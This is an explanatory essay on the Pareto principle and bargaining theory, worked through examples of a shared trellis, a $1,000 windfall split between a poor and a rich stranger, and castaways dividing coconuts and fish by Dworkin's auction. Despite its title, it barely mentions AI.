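# Why the Pareto principle does not settle how to share a windfall, and what follows for AI that serves many people

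## What the Pareto principle says

The Pareto principle is a rule from welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies whether one state of society is better than another. Under this rule, one should prefer any change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement, and they judge who is better off by each person's own preferences. The principle is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). The 80/20 rule, that a few causes produce most of the effects, is also called the Pareto principle but is a separate idea.

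Few people object to the Pareto principle when they first encounter it, but it settles few questions, and the fewest when something valuable turns up that nobody owns yet.

### One trellis, two gardens

A tall trellis stands between Ana's garden and Ben's. Each wants as many hours of sun a day as possible and doesn't care how much the other gets. They have exactly three options.

| | Ana's hours of sun | Ben's hours of sun |
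|---|---|---|
| Leave the trellis alone | 3 | 3 |
| Lower it | 6 | 4 |
| Move it into Ana's garden | 2 | 9 |

Lowering the trellis is a Pareto improvement on leaving it alone, since both neighbours gain, so the principle rules out doing nothing. It doesn't settle whether to lower the trellis or move it, because Ana would do better with it lowered and Ben with it moved.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. Lowering and moving are both efficient, and together they make up the Pareto frontier, the set of all feasible efficient outcomes. In symbols, let uᵢ(x) be a number that is higher the more person i likes outcome x. Then x is a Pareto improvement on y if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person i and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one person.

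The Pareto principle rules out leaving the trellis alone, which is the only equal outcome. Moving the trellis is efficient, but it is not a Pareto improvement on leaving it alone, because Ana would lose an hour. Replacing an inefficient outcome with an efficient one can therefore still leave someone worse off. These results depend on what Ana and Ben actually prefer. If Ben so resented Ana's six hours that he would rather leave the trellis alone than lower it, then lowering it would no longer be a Pareto improvement, and leaving it alone would join the frontier.

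Older textbooks use "Pareto optimal" for "Pareto efficient". Berthonnet and Delclite (2015), in *Pareto-Optimality or Pareto-Efficiency*, traced both terms through a database of 10,000 economics publications and found "efficiency" gradually replacing "optimality" since the 1970s. "Efficient" is the safer word because "optimal" suggests a single best outcome, and a frontier usually contains many outcomes.

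### Ranking, waste and losses

People use the principle for three different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One use of the Pareto principle is to rank outcomes. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, states that if each individual prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the state they all prefer. The principle leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, which is different from ranking them as tied. Suppose moving the trellis gave Ben ten hours of sun instead of nine. That would be better than the original move. If the original move had tied with lowering the trellis, the new one would have to beat lowering it. It doesn't, because Ana still prefers the lower trellis by four hours.

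The Pareto principle can also be used to test a single outcome for waste. An outcome is wasteful if a feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. For an outcome that passes this test, HET Website's *The Paretian System* prefers the French economist Maurice Allais's phrase "absence of distributable surplus" to the usual terms. Waste in this sense includes poor distribution as well as inefficient production. A country could grow its tea and coffee efficiently and still be wasteful if it sent the tea to the coffee drinkers and the coffee to the tea drinkers.

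The principle can also serve as a constraint that nobody may end up worse off than in some reference situation, called the baseline. (In bargaining theory, the baseline is what each party gets if there is no agreement.) If the baseline is the trellis as it now stands, lowering it is permissible but moving it is not, even though moving it is not wasteful. Now suppose that a wall stood there until last month, when each garden got two hours of sun. If that is the baseline, all three options are permissible, including the wasteful one.

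So the constraint needs a baseline, and somebody has to choose it. Ranking and testing for waste don't need a baseline, because both use people's preferences over what is feasible, regardless of where anyone started.

The choice of baseline can decide a political argument. In *Pareto Fail*, the commentator Bruenig considers a tax that takes only the growth in a rich person's income. The tax leaves the taxpayer with as much as last year but less than they expected, so the constraint forbids it if the baseline is expected income. Bruenig thinks that baseline is hopeless, because Americans' expectations probably add up to several times the income there will be. This objection seems right in practice, but it doesn't show which of the other baselines to use.

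It is easy to shift from using the Pareto principle as a ranking to using it as a constraint without noticing. In *Pareto's Revenge*, Kanbur (2005) recalls his outrage as a student at the principle's implication that nobody could declare society better off if a dollar were taken from a billionaire and given to a pauper. But as a ranking, the principle also gives no ground for declaring society worse off, and it treats a transfer from the pauper to the billionaire the same way. Only the constraint, with present wealth as the baseline, forbids taking the billionaire's dollar. Someone who argues "this is not a Pareto improvement, so we may not do it" has added that constraint to the ranking.

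*Equity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay in moral philosophy, splits the principle into the claim that one ought to make a change if it is a Pareto improvement and the claim that one ought to make a change only if it is. The "only if" claim seems wrong, because a university ought to hire the best-qualified candidate for a job even though this may leave the other candidates worse off. Changes that leave nobody worse off are very rare once one counts everyone affected, and the essay gives no example of a large public policy that qualifies. The "if" claim seems much safer, but it has a problem when two incompatible changes are both Pareto improvements and benefit different people, since it cannot be true that one ought to make each of them.

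The constraint still has some appeal, and Kanbur himself partly returned to it. He imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 and takes 30 from the other. A redesigned version gives each of them 30. Total poverty falls by 70 under the original reform and by 60 under the redesign, so anyone who simply adds up gains and losses must favour the original. Kanbur favours the redesign because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain cancel another's loss. He would still tax the rich to help the poor, so his no-loss constraint protects only poor people. That restriction is a moral judgment about whose losses count, and it comes from outside the Pareto principle.

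### Why the numbers cannot simply be added

One obvious way to choose between lowering the trellis and moving it is to add up how well off each plan makes the two neighbours. The numbers for this sum could come from utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes a person likes more. If the numbers also reflect how that person would choose between gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too. Even then, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u describes Ana's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b.

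This does no harm within one person's life, but it means we can't meaningfully add utilities across people. Suppose we use hours of sun as the measure of utility. Lowering the trellis then yields 6 + 4 = 10 and moving it yields 2 + 9 = 11, so moving it has the higher total. If we multiply Ana's numbers by ten, which changes nothing about what she wants, lowering yields 60 + 4 = 64 and moving yields 20 + 9 = 29, so lowering now has the higher total. Shifting the zero causes a different problem. If we add 100 to all of Ben's numbers, he looks far better off than Ana under every plan, though nothing in either garden has changed.

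By the Pareto principle, lowering the trellis is better than leaving it alone whatever units and zeros we choose for Ana's and Ben's utilities, because we compare each person's utilities only with their own. To add the two people's utilities together, we must first say how much a unit of Ana's is worth in units of Ben's, and preferences alone do not determine that.

### From Pareto to the 1930s

Pareto faced this problem himself. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) traces the idea through successive drafts, beginning with an 1894 article on free competition. At first, Pareto converted everyone's satisfaction into quantities of one reference good and added them up. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions were different kinds of quantity and so could not be summed.

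His revised argument uses plus and minus signs to analyze a small change in how a society produces its goods. Each person's change in satisfaction equals the amount of the reference good that the change is worth to them, multiplied by the satisfaction they get from a little more of that good. The first factor can be positive or negative, while the second is always positive, though its units differ from person to person. So if the change is worth a positive amount to everyone, everyone gains, whatever the units are. If it is worth a positive amount to some and a negative amount to others, some gain and others lose, and whether the gains outweigh the losses cannot be determined from the signs alone.

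Pareto knew that he had left distribution out. He wrote that liberals and socialists could accept his theorem equally, because it concerned production and had no bearing on who gets the goods. On Mornati's account, he had looked for a proof that a free economy is better than a socialist one and found that pure economics could not provide it. The economist John Quiggin gives a less charitable account of his motive in *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015), which presents Pareto as trying to undermine an older liberalism that aimed at the greatest total happiness. That doctrine tended to favour equality, because an extra pound does more for a poor household than for a rich one. The two accounts are compatible, and in either case a criterion that provides no way to weigh the poor household's gain against the rich one's loss gives no support to redistribution.

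Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, dates the finished statement to 1906 and reports that economists more or less forgot it for three decades. It returned after an attack on comparing different people's well-being. Lionel Robbins, who led the attack, held that such comparisons had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in 1938, in a passage that Sen (1999) quotes in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Economists who agreed with Robbins could no longer claim, as economists, that a pound matters more to the poor. They could still endorse a change that everyone preferred, so they valued highly a criterion that needed no comparison between people. From the 1940s, the Pareto comparison was the one basic test of social improvement in what its practitioners called the "new welfare economics".

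Sen thinks critics of maximising total utility objected to the wrong part of it. Its defect is that it ignores how the total is spread. Someone whose disability makes it harder to turn income into wellbeing would get a smaller share, because the same money produces more utility for others. Instead of objecting to that, the critics rejected comparisons of utility between people, which left them unable to say that anyone was getting too little.

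The new criterion soon proved too strict for practical use, because nearly every policy has losers. In the late 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they paid. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement. If the winners do pay, Kanbur points out, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and the new test adds nothing. If they don't, calling the change an improvement means adding up gains and losses with equal weight, which is the step that Robbins had ruled out. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, find that the standard case for free trade still relies on the potential version.

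### What the principle has going for it, and what Sen said

Everyone who gains from a Pareto improvement consents to it, and nobody loses by it, so we don't need a theory of justice to see that passing one up is a waste. In the 1890s the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell built a theory of just taxation on unanimity. One objection, which Chang recounts, is Sen's argument that a personal right, such as the right to read a book that others disapprove of, can lead to outcomes that everybody likes less than some alternative. But such cases are unusual, and the principle is generally about as uncontroversial as anything in the subject.

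The Pareto principle is uncontroversial because it avoids every question on which people's interests conflict. Albert and Hahnel point out in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that infinitely many allocations are Pareto optimal, so being Pareto optimal cannot be enough to make an allocation the best one. Sen made the point in 1970, in a line Kanbur remembers hearing at a seminar as "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." A country where a few families own everything and the rest go hungry may well be Pareto optimal, if feeding the hungry would leave those families any worse off.

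### Windfalls

A windfall is a newly available resource that nobody has earned and nobody has a settled prior claim to. Money found in the street is a small windfall, and a newly discovered oil field may be a very large one. Whether a resource qualifies is often debatable. Bruenig holds that next year's national income belongs to nobody because nobody has received it yet, but people counting on their share will disagree.

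What people already have normally serves as the starting point for applying the Pareto principle, because it shows which changes would make them worse off. A windfall comes with no such starting point, so almost every way of sharing it without waste satisfies the principle, including giving all of it to one person.

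## A thousand dollars for a rich stranger and a poor one

Paul has $100 and Rita has $10,000. They are strangers, and each wants as much money as possible and doesn't care what the other gets. Someone leaves them $1,000 to share. If Paul takes $600 and Rita takes $400, neither can get another dollar without taking it from the other, so the split is Pareto efficient. The same goes for $5 and $995, or for $1,000 and nothing. Each of these splits makes at least one of them richer and neither poorer, so each is also a Pareto improvement on leaving the money alone. The Pareto principle only rules out leaving part of the $1,000 unclaimed.

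How much this leaves open depends on how large the windfall is compared with what people already have. Call Rita's holding a, Paul's holding b and the windfall W, and let x be the part of the windfall that goes to Paul. He ends up with b + x out of a total of a + b + W, and x can be anything from 0 to W. His final share of everything can therefore lie anywhere from

b/(a + b + W) to (b + W)/(a + b + W),

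a range of width W/(a + b + W). Without a windfall the width is zero, because the only way to harm nobody is to leave both holdings as they are. With $1,000 to share, Paul can end up with anything from 0.9% to 9.9% of the total. With $1 million, he can end up with anything from 0.01% to 99%. The width approaches one as the windfall grows, so the Pareto principle settles less the more there is to share.

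The range of efficient splits also grows with the number of people. If n people share a windfall W, we can choose the shares of n − 1 of them freely, as long as these don't add up to more than W, and the last person gets the rest. The efficient splits therefore form a set with n − 1 dimensions. For two people this is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle in which each corner gives everything to one person.

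*Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) goes further and argues that, outside extreme cases, every real state of the world is Pareto optimal, so any policy analysis has to make political statements. That seems too strong where there is waste, as with the trellis, but it is about right for cash that people want more of.

### What different rules give Paul

A selection rule is any further principle that picks one outcome from the Pareto frontier. Most selection rules use utilities instead of dollars, so we need an assumption about how much utility money brings. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, which means each doubling of a person's money adds the same utility. Paul's gain from x dollars is then ln((100 + x)/100), and Rita's gain from the rest is ln((11,000 − x)/10,000). The whole $1,000 would raise Paul's utility by ln 11, or about 2.398, which is the utility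 of more than three doublings. It would raise Rita's by ln 1.1, or about 0.095, which is roughly a seventh of the utility of one doubling.

| Selection rule | What it requires | Paul gets | Paul's gain | Rita's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utility gains | Paul's gain = Rita's gain | $10 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Nash bargaining | Largest Paul's gain × Rita's gain | $348 | 1.500 | 0.063 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Paul's gain ÷ 2.398 = Rita's gain ÷ 0.095 | $368 | 1.543 | 0.061 |
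| Equal division | Same number of dollars each | $500 | 1.792 | 0.049 |
| Largest sum of utilities | Largest Paul's utility + Rita's utility | $1,000 | 2.398 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the worst off | Highest final utility for whoever has less | $1,000 | 2.398 | 0 |

All of these splits are efficient and harm nobody, and Paul's part varies by a factor of a hundred.

Equal division is the only rule in the table that doesn't use utility, so it gives $500 each whatever we assume about the value of money. Neither person would prefer the other's share. In the economist Rasmusen's bargaining model, people also end up splitting equally, because whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

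The rule of equal utility gains gives Paul the least, although it sounds like the most egalitarian rule. Under logarithmic utility, equal gains mean equal percentage growth. Paul goes from $100 to $109.90 and Rita from $10,000 to $10,990.10, so both grow by 9.9% and Rita remains a hundred times as rich as Paul. In general, the rule divides the windfall in proportion to what people already have, so Paul gets W·b/(a + b).

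Making the worst-off person as well off as possible is also a way to care about equality, but it concerns where people end up instead of how much they gain. Paul is the poorer of the two under every split, so he gets all $1,000. Anyone who says the two should be treated equally has to say whether they mean equal gains or equal final positions, because the choice changes Paul's share by $990.

Maximizing the sum of utilities also gives Paul everything. If Paul gets x dollars and Rita gets the rest, one more dollar would add about 1/(100 + x) to his utility and about 1/(11,000 − x) to hers. Even the thousandth dollar adds about nine times as much to Paul's utility as it would to Rita's. If the windfall were larger, both this rule and the worst-off rule would give Paul the first $9,900, making him as rich as Rita, and split the rest equally.

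To compare rules like these, economists usually start from axioms, properties that a good rule ought to have, and work out which rules have them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the results. The equal-gains rule is the only one with four properties, as Ehud Kalai showed in 1977:

- No feasible outcome is better for everyone.
- If the problem is the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
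- Shifting the zero of someone's utility scale makes no difference to the outcome.
- Nobody loses when more options become available.

The last of these properties is a strong point in the rule's favour, because under a rule without it, someone can have a reason to hide or block an opportunity that would help the group.

But the equal-gains rule and the largest-sum rule both depend on the units of people's utilities, which are arbitrary. If we multiply Rita's utilities by 10, the largest-sum rule gives Paul $909 instead of $1,000. If we multiply them by 110 instead, it gives Rita everything. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi provides a reason to add up weighted utilities but doesn't specify the weights.

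### Nash's rule and why it favours Rita

The mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a rule that doesn't depend on the units. He considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way, where each can refuse and fall back on a known baseline. For Paul and Rita, the baseline is that both keep what they have and nobody gets the $1,000. (If either could threaten to make the other worse off than that, the baseline itself would be in dispute.) In the form Kıbrıs gives them, Nash's axioms are:

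- **Pareto optimality:** the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem is the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or unit of someone's utility doesn't change who gets what.
- **Contraction independence:** if some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains available, it remains the choice. Nash's successors often call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

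Only one rule satisfies all four, and it chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains. To prove this, we can choose units for Paul's and Rita's utilities so that the outcome with the largest product gives each of them a gain of 1. Then no available outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, Paul and Rita could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a gain of 1 each otherwise, and the product of their expected gains would be more than 1.

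If they could have any gains that add up to 2 or less, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require each to gain 1. The real problem allows only some of these outcomes, but it includes the one in which each gains 1. By contraction independence, that is also the solution to the real problem.

In dollars, this solution gives Paul $348 and Rita $652. If they each got $500, Paul's gain would be 1.792, and one more dollar would increase it by about 0.09%. Rita's gain would be only 0.049, and one more dollar would increase it by about 0.20%. Moving a dollar from Paul to Rita therefore raises the product of their gains, and further transfers keep raising it until Paul is down to $348. Rita gets more because the first few dollars add so much to Paul's gain that each later dollar increases it by only a small percentage, while Rita's later dollars are worth nearly as much to her as her first.

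The size of the windfall also affects the split. If Paul and Rita were sharing one dollar, Nash's rule would give Paul 49.9 cents. Nash notes that two bargainers get the same money profit when utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant range. One dollar is small enough for that to hold for both of them, but $1,000 is too much for it to hold for Paul, since it is ten times everything he has.

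Economists often describe the result in terms of risk. Paul would accept $232 for certain in place of a coin toss for the whole $1,000, while Rita would want $488. Because Paul is so keen to avoid leaving with nothing, he is in a weak position to hold out for more. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union wants to keep a high tariff on imports from it. Nash's rule sets the tariff at one half when neither side minds risk, but at one third when the candidate country is more averse to risk.

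Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, doubt this explanation. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, Nash's rule picks a definite division, not a gamble, so it is strange that their attitudes to gambles should matter. The usual theory of utility uses one curve to describe both how someone feels about risk and how much they value extra money. Volij and Winter use a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari that separates the two. Under it, changes in risk aversion don't affect the division when both people are risk-averse. Extra money also keeps its full value however much someone has, so Nash's rule would give Paul and Rita $500 each. This suggests that Rita's advantage comes from how fast money loses its value to Paul, and that his fear of risk is only an indirect way of describing this.

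Whether Rita's advantage is a defect depends on what the rule is for. Nash meant it to describe what rational bargainers would agree on. That reading has some support from a model in which two people take turns making offers. Kıbrıs reports that the result approaches Nash's solution as the bargainers become more patient. Others use the rule to advise an arbitrator. The prediction that a poor person settles for less is quite believable, but the rule is much less appealing as advice to someone with $1,000 to hand out, since it gives Paul less money because he needs it more.

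An arbitrator who used the rule would also have to learn Paul's and Rita's utilities, and each of them would have a reason to lie. If Paul claimed that the thousandth dollar was worth as much to him as the first, and Rita told the truth, he would get about $506. Each of them does best by making this claim, whatever the other does. If both make it, the rule divides the money equally.

### The objection from Kalai and Smorodinsky

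Most criticism of Nash's axioms has been about contraction independence. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with individual monotonicity, kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and proved that these four axioms lead to a different unique solution. Individual monotonicity requires that you not end up worse off when new options appear and the best that the other person could hope for stays the same.

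Nash's rule can violate it. Suppose we measure each person's gain as a percentage of the most they could gain. Rita and Paul can give 100 to either one of them and nothing to the other, or compromise on 75 each. They can also choose between options by lottery. Nash's rule picks the compromise. Then a new option becomes available that gives Rita 100 and Paul 70. For any given gain to Rita, Paul can now have at least as much as before. But the new option has a larger product of gains than the compromise (7,000 against 5,625), so Nash's rule picks it and Paul drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give each of them about 77.

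Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had, and makes that fraction as large as possible. When Paul gets $368, he and Rita each get about 64% of their largest possible gain. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends the rule to larger groups and modifies it to make the smallest fraction as large as possible first, then the next smallest, and so on.

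The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has its own awkward feature, which is that a cap on what someone may receive can reduce their share even when that share was already below the cap. Suppose a benefits regulation prevents Paul from accepting more than $400. The most he could gain falls from ln 11 to ln 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts his share from $368 to $243. Nash's rule still gives him $348. In a negotiation, it might make sense that losing your best case weakens your claim. But if an outsider is simply dividing money between two people, it seems hard to justify taking $125 from Paul because of the cap.

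Contraction independence may also be less essential to Nash's rule than his proof suggests. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) derives the same solution without it, from a model based on the smallest differences that people can notice. Symmetry matters more for choosing a particular split. If we drop it and keep Nash's other three axioms, we can give each person a weight for bargaining power, and every split in which both get something results from some choice of weights. For example, giving Paul about 68% of the bargaining power leads to equal division.

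### How much does Rita's utility count?

Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and a third rule that doesn't depend on units, relative utilitarianism, all give Paul similar amounts. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utility to run from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, then adds the results. It gives Paul $324. One might take this agreement as evidence that the right answer is around $350.

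I don't think it is strong evidence, because all three rules measure a person's gain against what that person could gain, and Rita could gain very little. This amounts to counting each unit of her logarithmic utility as worth about 24 or 25 of Paul's. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong essay, describes the general problem. Once we rescale everyone's utility this way, we can't tell whether Bob was using bigger numbers or really had a billion times more at stake.

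To avoid this we have to compare Paul's utility with Rita's, despite Robbins's objection. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that rough comparisons are often possible. We can compare a comfortable person with someone dying of a haemorrhagic fever, though it may be hopeless to ask which of two comfortable people is happier. If we refuse all comparisons, every efficient outcome is as good as every other, but Pivato shows that even weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a fairly small part of the frontier.

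Suppose we want to maximize the sum of utilities but are very unsure how to compare Rita's utility with Paul's. We will say only that one unit of Rita's logarithmic utility is worth between a tenth of a unit and ten units of Paul's. Even with this hundredfold uncertainty, Paul should get at least $909 of the $1,000. People who reject this result must either think that Rita's utility counts for much more than that or object to adding up utilities, perhaps because they think Rita has an equal claim to money that neither of them earned.

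### Could the winners compensate the losers?

The compensation test that Kaldor and Hicks proposed cannot rank the ways of splitting the $1,000. Suppose we move from $500 each to $800 for Paul and $200 for Rita. Paul gains $300 and Rita loses $300, so he could compensate her only by handing over his entire gain, which would put them back where they started. The same is true of a move in the opposite direction. The two of them have $11,100 between them under every split, so no split passes the test against any other.

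The Kaldor–Hicks test does rank some outcomes when people put different money values on the thing they are sharing. In the essay on side payments, Alice and Bob share a pile of tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The version discussed in the comments has 100 tokens. If they can trade nothing else, Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each, which wastes half a billion dollars. Bob should take all the tokens and pay Alice something. The test supports giving Bob the tokens, but it doesn't determine how much of the resulting billion dollars he should pay her. The essay proposes half, because neither can get the money without the other's agreement. One commenter objects that this gives no value to Bob's better exchange rate. Another thinks a purely rational Alice shouldn't expect more than $1, the most she could have made from the tokens herself.

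When the test does rank outcomes, it tends to favour the rich. Pivato makes this criticism of methods that use money as a stand-in for utility, because a dollar usually matters less to richer people. Suppose the windfall is a small boat that would add 0.05 to the logarithmic utility of either Paul or Rita. Paul would give up the boat for about $5, and Rita would pay up to $488 for it. The test therefore favours moving the boat from Paul to Rita, whether or not she pays him, even though they would enjoy it equally.

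### What if they care about each other?

So far, Paul and Rita have cared only about themselves. Real people often care about others, and this can make some splits inefficient. Suppose two people start with nothing, and each has the utility function

ln(own share) + 0.25·ln(other's share).

Someone with a share s of the windfall gains about 1/s per unit from a little more money and loses about 0.25/(1 − s) per unit because the other person has less. These are equal when s is 80%. Above that, the person with the larger share would prefer to give some of it away. Every split that leaves either person with less than 20% is inefficient, because both would prefer a more equal one. Splits that give each person between 20% and 80% are all efficient. If we replace 0.25 with another weight α between 0 and 1, the efficient range runs from α/(1 + α) to 1/(1 + α). It shrinks to an equal split only when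 α is 1 and each person cares about the other as much as about themselves.

Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, built a theory of government transfers on this kind of concern. If the rich care about the poor, a transfer from rich to poor can benefit both, and then even someone who accepts only the Pareto principle should support it. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, the economist James Buchanan at first made a broader case for redistribution than Hochman and Rodgers did, but later turned against the idea.

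For Paul and Rita, the result depends on how much Rita cares about Paul. If she puts a weight of 0.25 on his utility, she would want him to have 20% of their combined money. She would give him the whole $1,000 and another $1,120 of her own, so the only efficient way to split the windfall is to give it all to Paul. But if Rita cared that much and knew about Paul, she would have given him $1,920 before the windfall arrived. If she was content to keep her $10,000 while he had $100, her weight on his utility can't be more than 0.01. With that weight, her favourite split gives Paul $9.90. Only the splits that give him less than that become inefficient, and everything from $9.90 to $1,000 is still efficient.

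This kind of conclusion is harder to draw from what people keep when many people are involved. In *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* (2007), Waldmann claims that redistribution can be a Pareto improvement even if people give strangers' wellbeing a weight of only 0.00001. For example, if a million people have $10,000 each and a million have $100 each, a rich person who gives a poor person one dollar loses about 0.0001 in utility and gains only 0.0000001 from knowing that the poor person is better off, so she keeps it. But if a tax takes a dollar from every rich person and gives a dollar to every poor person, she loses the same 0.0001 from her own dollar and another 0.001 out of concern for the other taxpayers. She also gains 0.1 from the improvement in a million poor people's lives, so she would vote for the tax.

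If every rich person had these preferences, they would want the tax to rise until the poor had about nine-tenths as much money as they did. Rich people who oppose much smaller transfers presumably either don't care about strangers in this way or don't believe the transfers work. The argument also requires every rich person to care at least a little about strangers, because the tax would leave anyone who didn't care worse off and so would not be a Pareto improvement.

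## Castaways sharing out an island nobody owns

Every way of sharing out Paul and Rita's cash was efficient because both of them wanted the same thing. Thomson (2007) points out in *Fair Allocation Rules* that when there is more than one good and tastes differ, some divisions are inefficient, including an equal split of every good.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explored this case in 1981 with a story about a shipwreck. The survivors reach an uninhabited island with no belongings, find plenty of natural resources, and want to share them fairly. They give everyone the same number of clamshells to use as money and appoint an auctioneer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, the auctioneer divides the resources into lots, proposes a price for each, and keeps adjusting the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

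Suppose there are two castaways, Ann and Ben, and the island has 10 coconuts and 10 fish. If c is the number of coconuts someone gets and f the number of fish, their utilities are

Ann: c^0.75·f^0.25  Ben: c^0.25·f^0.75.

Both like a mixture, but Ann prefers more coconuts and Ben prefers more fish. For both of them, a share with five of each food has a utility of 5, one with six of each has a utility of 6, and so on. A utility of 5.7 therefore means that the person finds the share just as good as 5.7 of each food.

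If each has 100 clamshells, coconuts and fish both sell for 10 clamshells apiece. Ann spends three quarters of her clamshells on coconuts and gets 7.5 coconuts and 2.5 fish, while Ben gets the reverse. Each values their share as much as 5.70 coconuts and 5.70 fish. If they had halved both piles, each would have had only five of each food, and both could still have gained by trading. Ann would have given up to three fish per coconut for a little more coconut, and Ben would have accepted as little as a third of a fish per coconut.

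### What trade does with unequal starts

The auction has the same result as giving each castaway half of everything and letting them trade at market prices. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that the outcome is Pareto efficient if people trade freely at prices none of them can influence.

To see why, suppose some other division of the food would suit Ben better and Ann no worse. Ben's new share must cost more than his budget, or he would have bought it. Ann's new share must cost at least as much as her budget, or she could have bought it and spent the change on more food. So the new division must cost more than the old one. But both contain the same ten coconuts and ten fish at the same prices, so they cost the same, and no such division can exist.

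The theorem assumes that there is a market for everything people care about, that people know what they are buying, and that nobody's consumption affects anyone else. It fails if, for example, Ben's fire smokes out Ann's hut. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people have incomplete information, markets generally miss improvements that a government could make even with no better information.

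The theorem says nothing about who starts with what. The table shows where trade takes Ann and Ben from three different starting points.

| Ann's starting share of both foods | Ann ends with | Ben ends with | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.5 coconuts, 2.5 fish | 2.5 coconuts, 7.5 fish | 5.70 of each | 5.70 of each |
| Six tenths | 8.18 coconuts, 3.33 fish | 1.82 coconuts, 6.67 fish | 6.54 of each | 4.82 of each |
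| Nine tenths | 9.64 coconuts, 7.5 fish | 0.36 coconuts, 2.5 fish | 9.06 of each | 1.54 of each |

All three outcomes are efficient. In the last one, trade helps Ben a lot because he started with only one of each food, but he is still far poorer than Ann. Trade removes the waste from a distribution and leaves most of the inequality in place.

The second fundamental theorem says roughly the reverse of the first: any efficient outcome can come about through trade, provided that we can first rearrange what people start with. This theorem needs a further assumption, which is that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. In the example, the efficient outcomes are those in which Ann's fish and coconuts satisfy

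f = 5c/(45 − 4c),

and each of them results from some starting point. Several starting points can lead to the same outcome. If Ann starts with all the fish and Ben with all the coconuts, they still trade their way to 7.5 and 2.5, because ten fish and ten coconuts have the same market value.

Pareto anticipated the second theorem in 1906, when he suggested that a collectivist state should first decide how to distribute goods and then let people trade them. Economists often cite the theorem as a reason to separate questions of fairness and efficiency, and it also comes up in debates about how to share wealth from AI. Blaug called it a "fairy tale" for applied purposes. To apply it, the state would have to transfer holdings without changing how hard people work or what they reveal about themselves, and governments rarely know enough to do that.

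Even if such transfers were easy, the theorem would only replace the question of which efficient outcome to choose with the question of what everyone should start with. The castaways own nothing yet, so they have to make up a starting point, and Dworkin's equal clamshells are one way to do so. Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* quotes him as saying that the auction would have no appeal if the castaways "had struggled ashore with different amounts of money in their pockets".

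### The envy test

Dworkin's standard for a fair division was that nobody should prefer someone else's share to their own. Economists call such a division envy-free. Duncan Foley introduced the test to economics in 1967, and in 1974 Hal Varian studied how it combines with efficiency. Thomson has found a 1953 version by Jan Tinbergen, who had worked it out in conversations with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. The name is slightly misleading, because a division fails the test if anyone would rather have another person's share, whether or not they feel resentment.

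The test has a great advantage over most of the rules for dividing Paul and Rita's $1,000 because it never compares one person's utility with another's. To apply it to Ben, we only need to know how he ranks the two shares. If he and Ann were sharing cash, an equal split would be the only efficient division to pass the test.

When everyone starts with the same number of clamshells, the auction never leaves anyone preferring another person's share. Ben could have afforded Ann's share but chose something else, so he can't prefer hers. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* (2019) credits Varian with the general result that trade from equal shares is efficient and envy-free under standard assumptions.

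If Ann starts with nine tenths of everything, the outcome fails the test because Ben envies her. Her final share would be worth as much to him as 7.99 of each food, while his own is worth 1.54. But the test doesn't require an equal start. If they trade from unequal starts, Ben doesn't envy Ann until she begins with more than about 63% of everything. An efficient outcome passes if Ann gets between 6.34 and 8.39 coconuts, along with between 1.61 and 3.66 fish. At the lower end of these ranges, Ben's share is worth 6.82 of each food to him, and Ann's is worth only 4.50 to her. She would rather have had half of each pile, but she wouldn't swap with Ben, because he has mostly fish.

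Heath (2004) argues in *Dworkin's auction* that there is no conceptual connection between envy-freeness and the auction, although Dworkin makes it seem as if there is. The example supports at least part of this criticism. An auction with unequal clamshells clears just as well and can produce envy, and many envy-free divisions could never come from an auction with equal clamshells. If Dworkin's auction is fair, it is because everyone has the same number of clamshells, and we need a separate reason for that equality.

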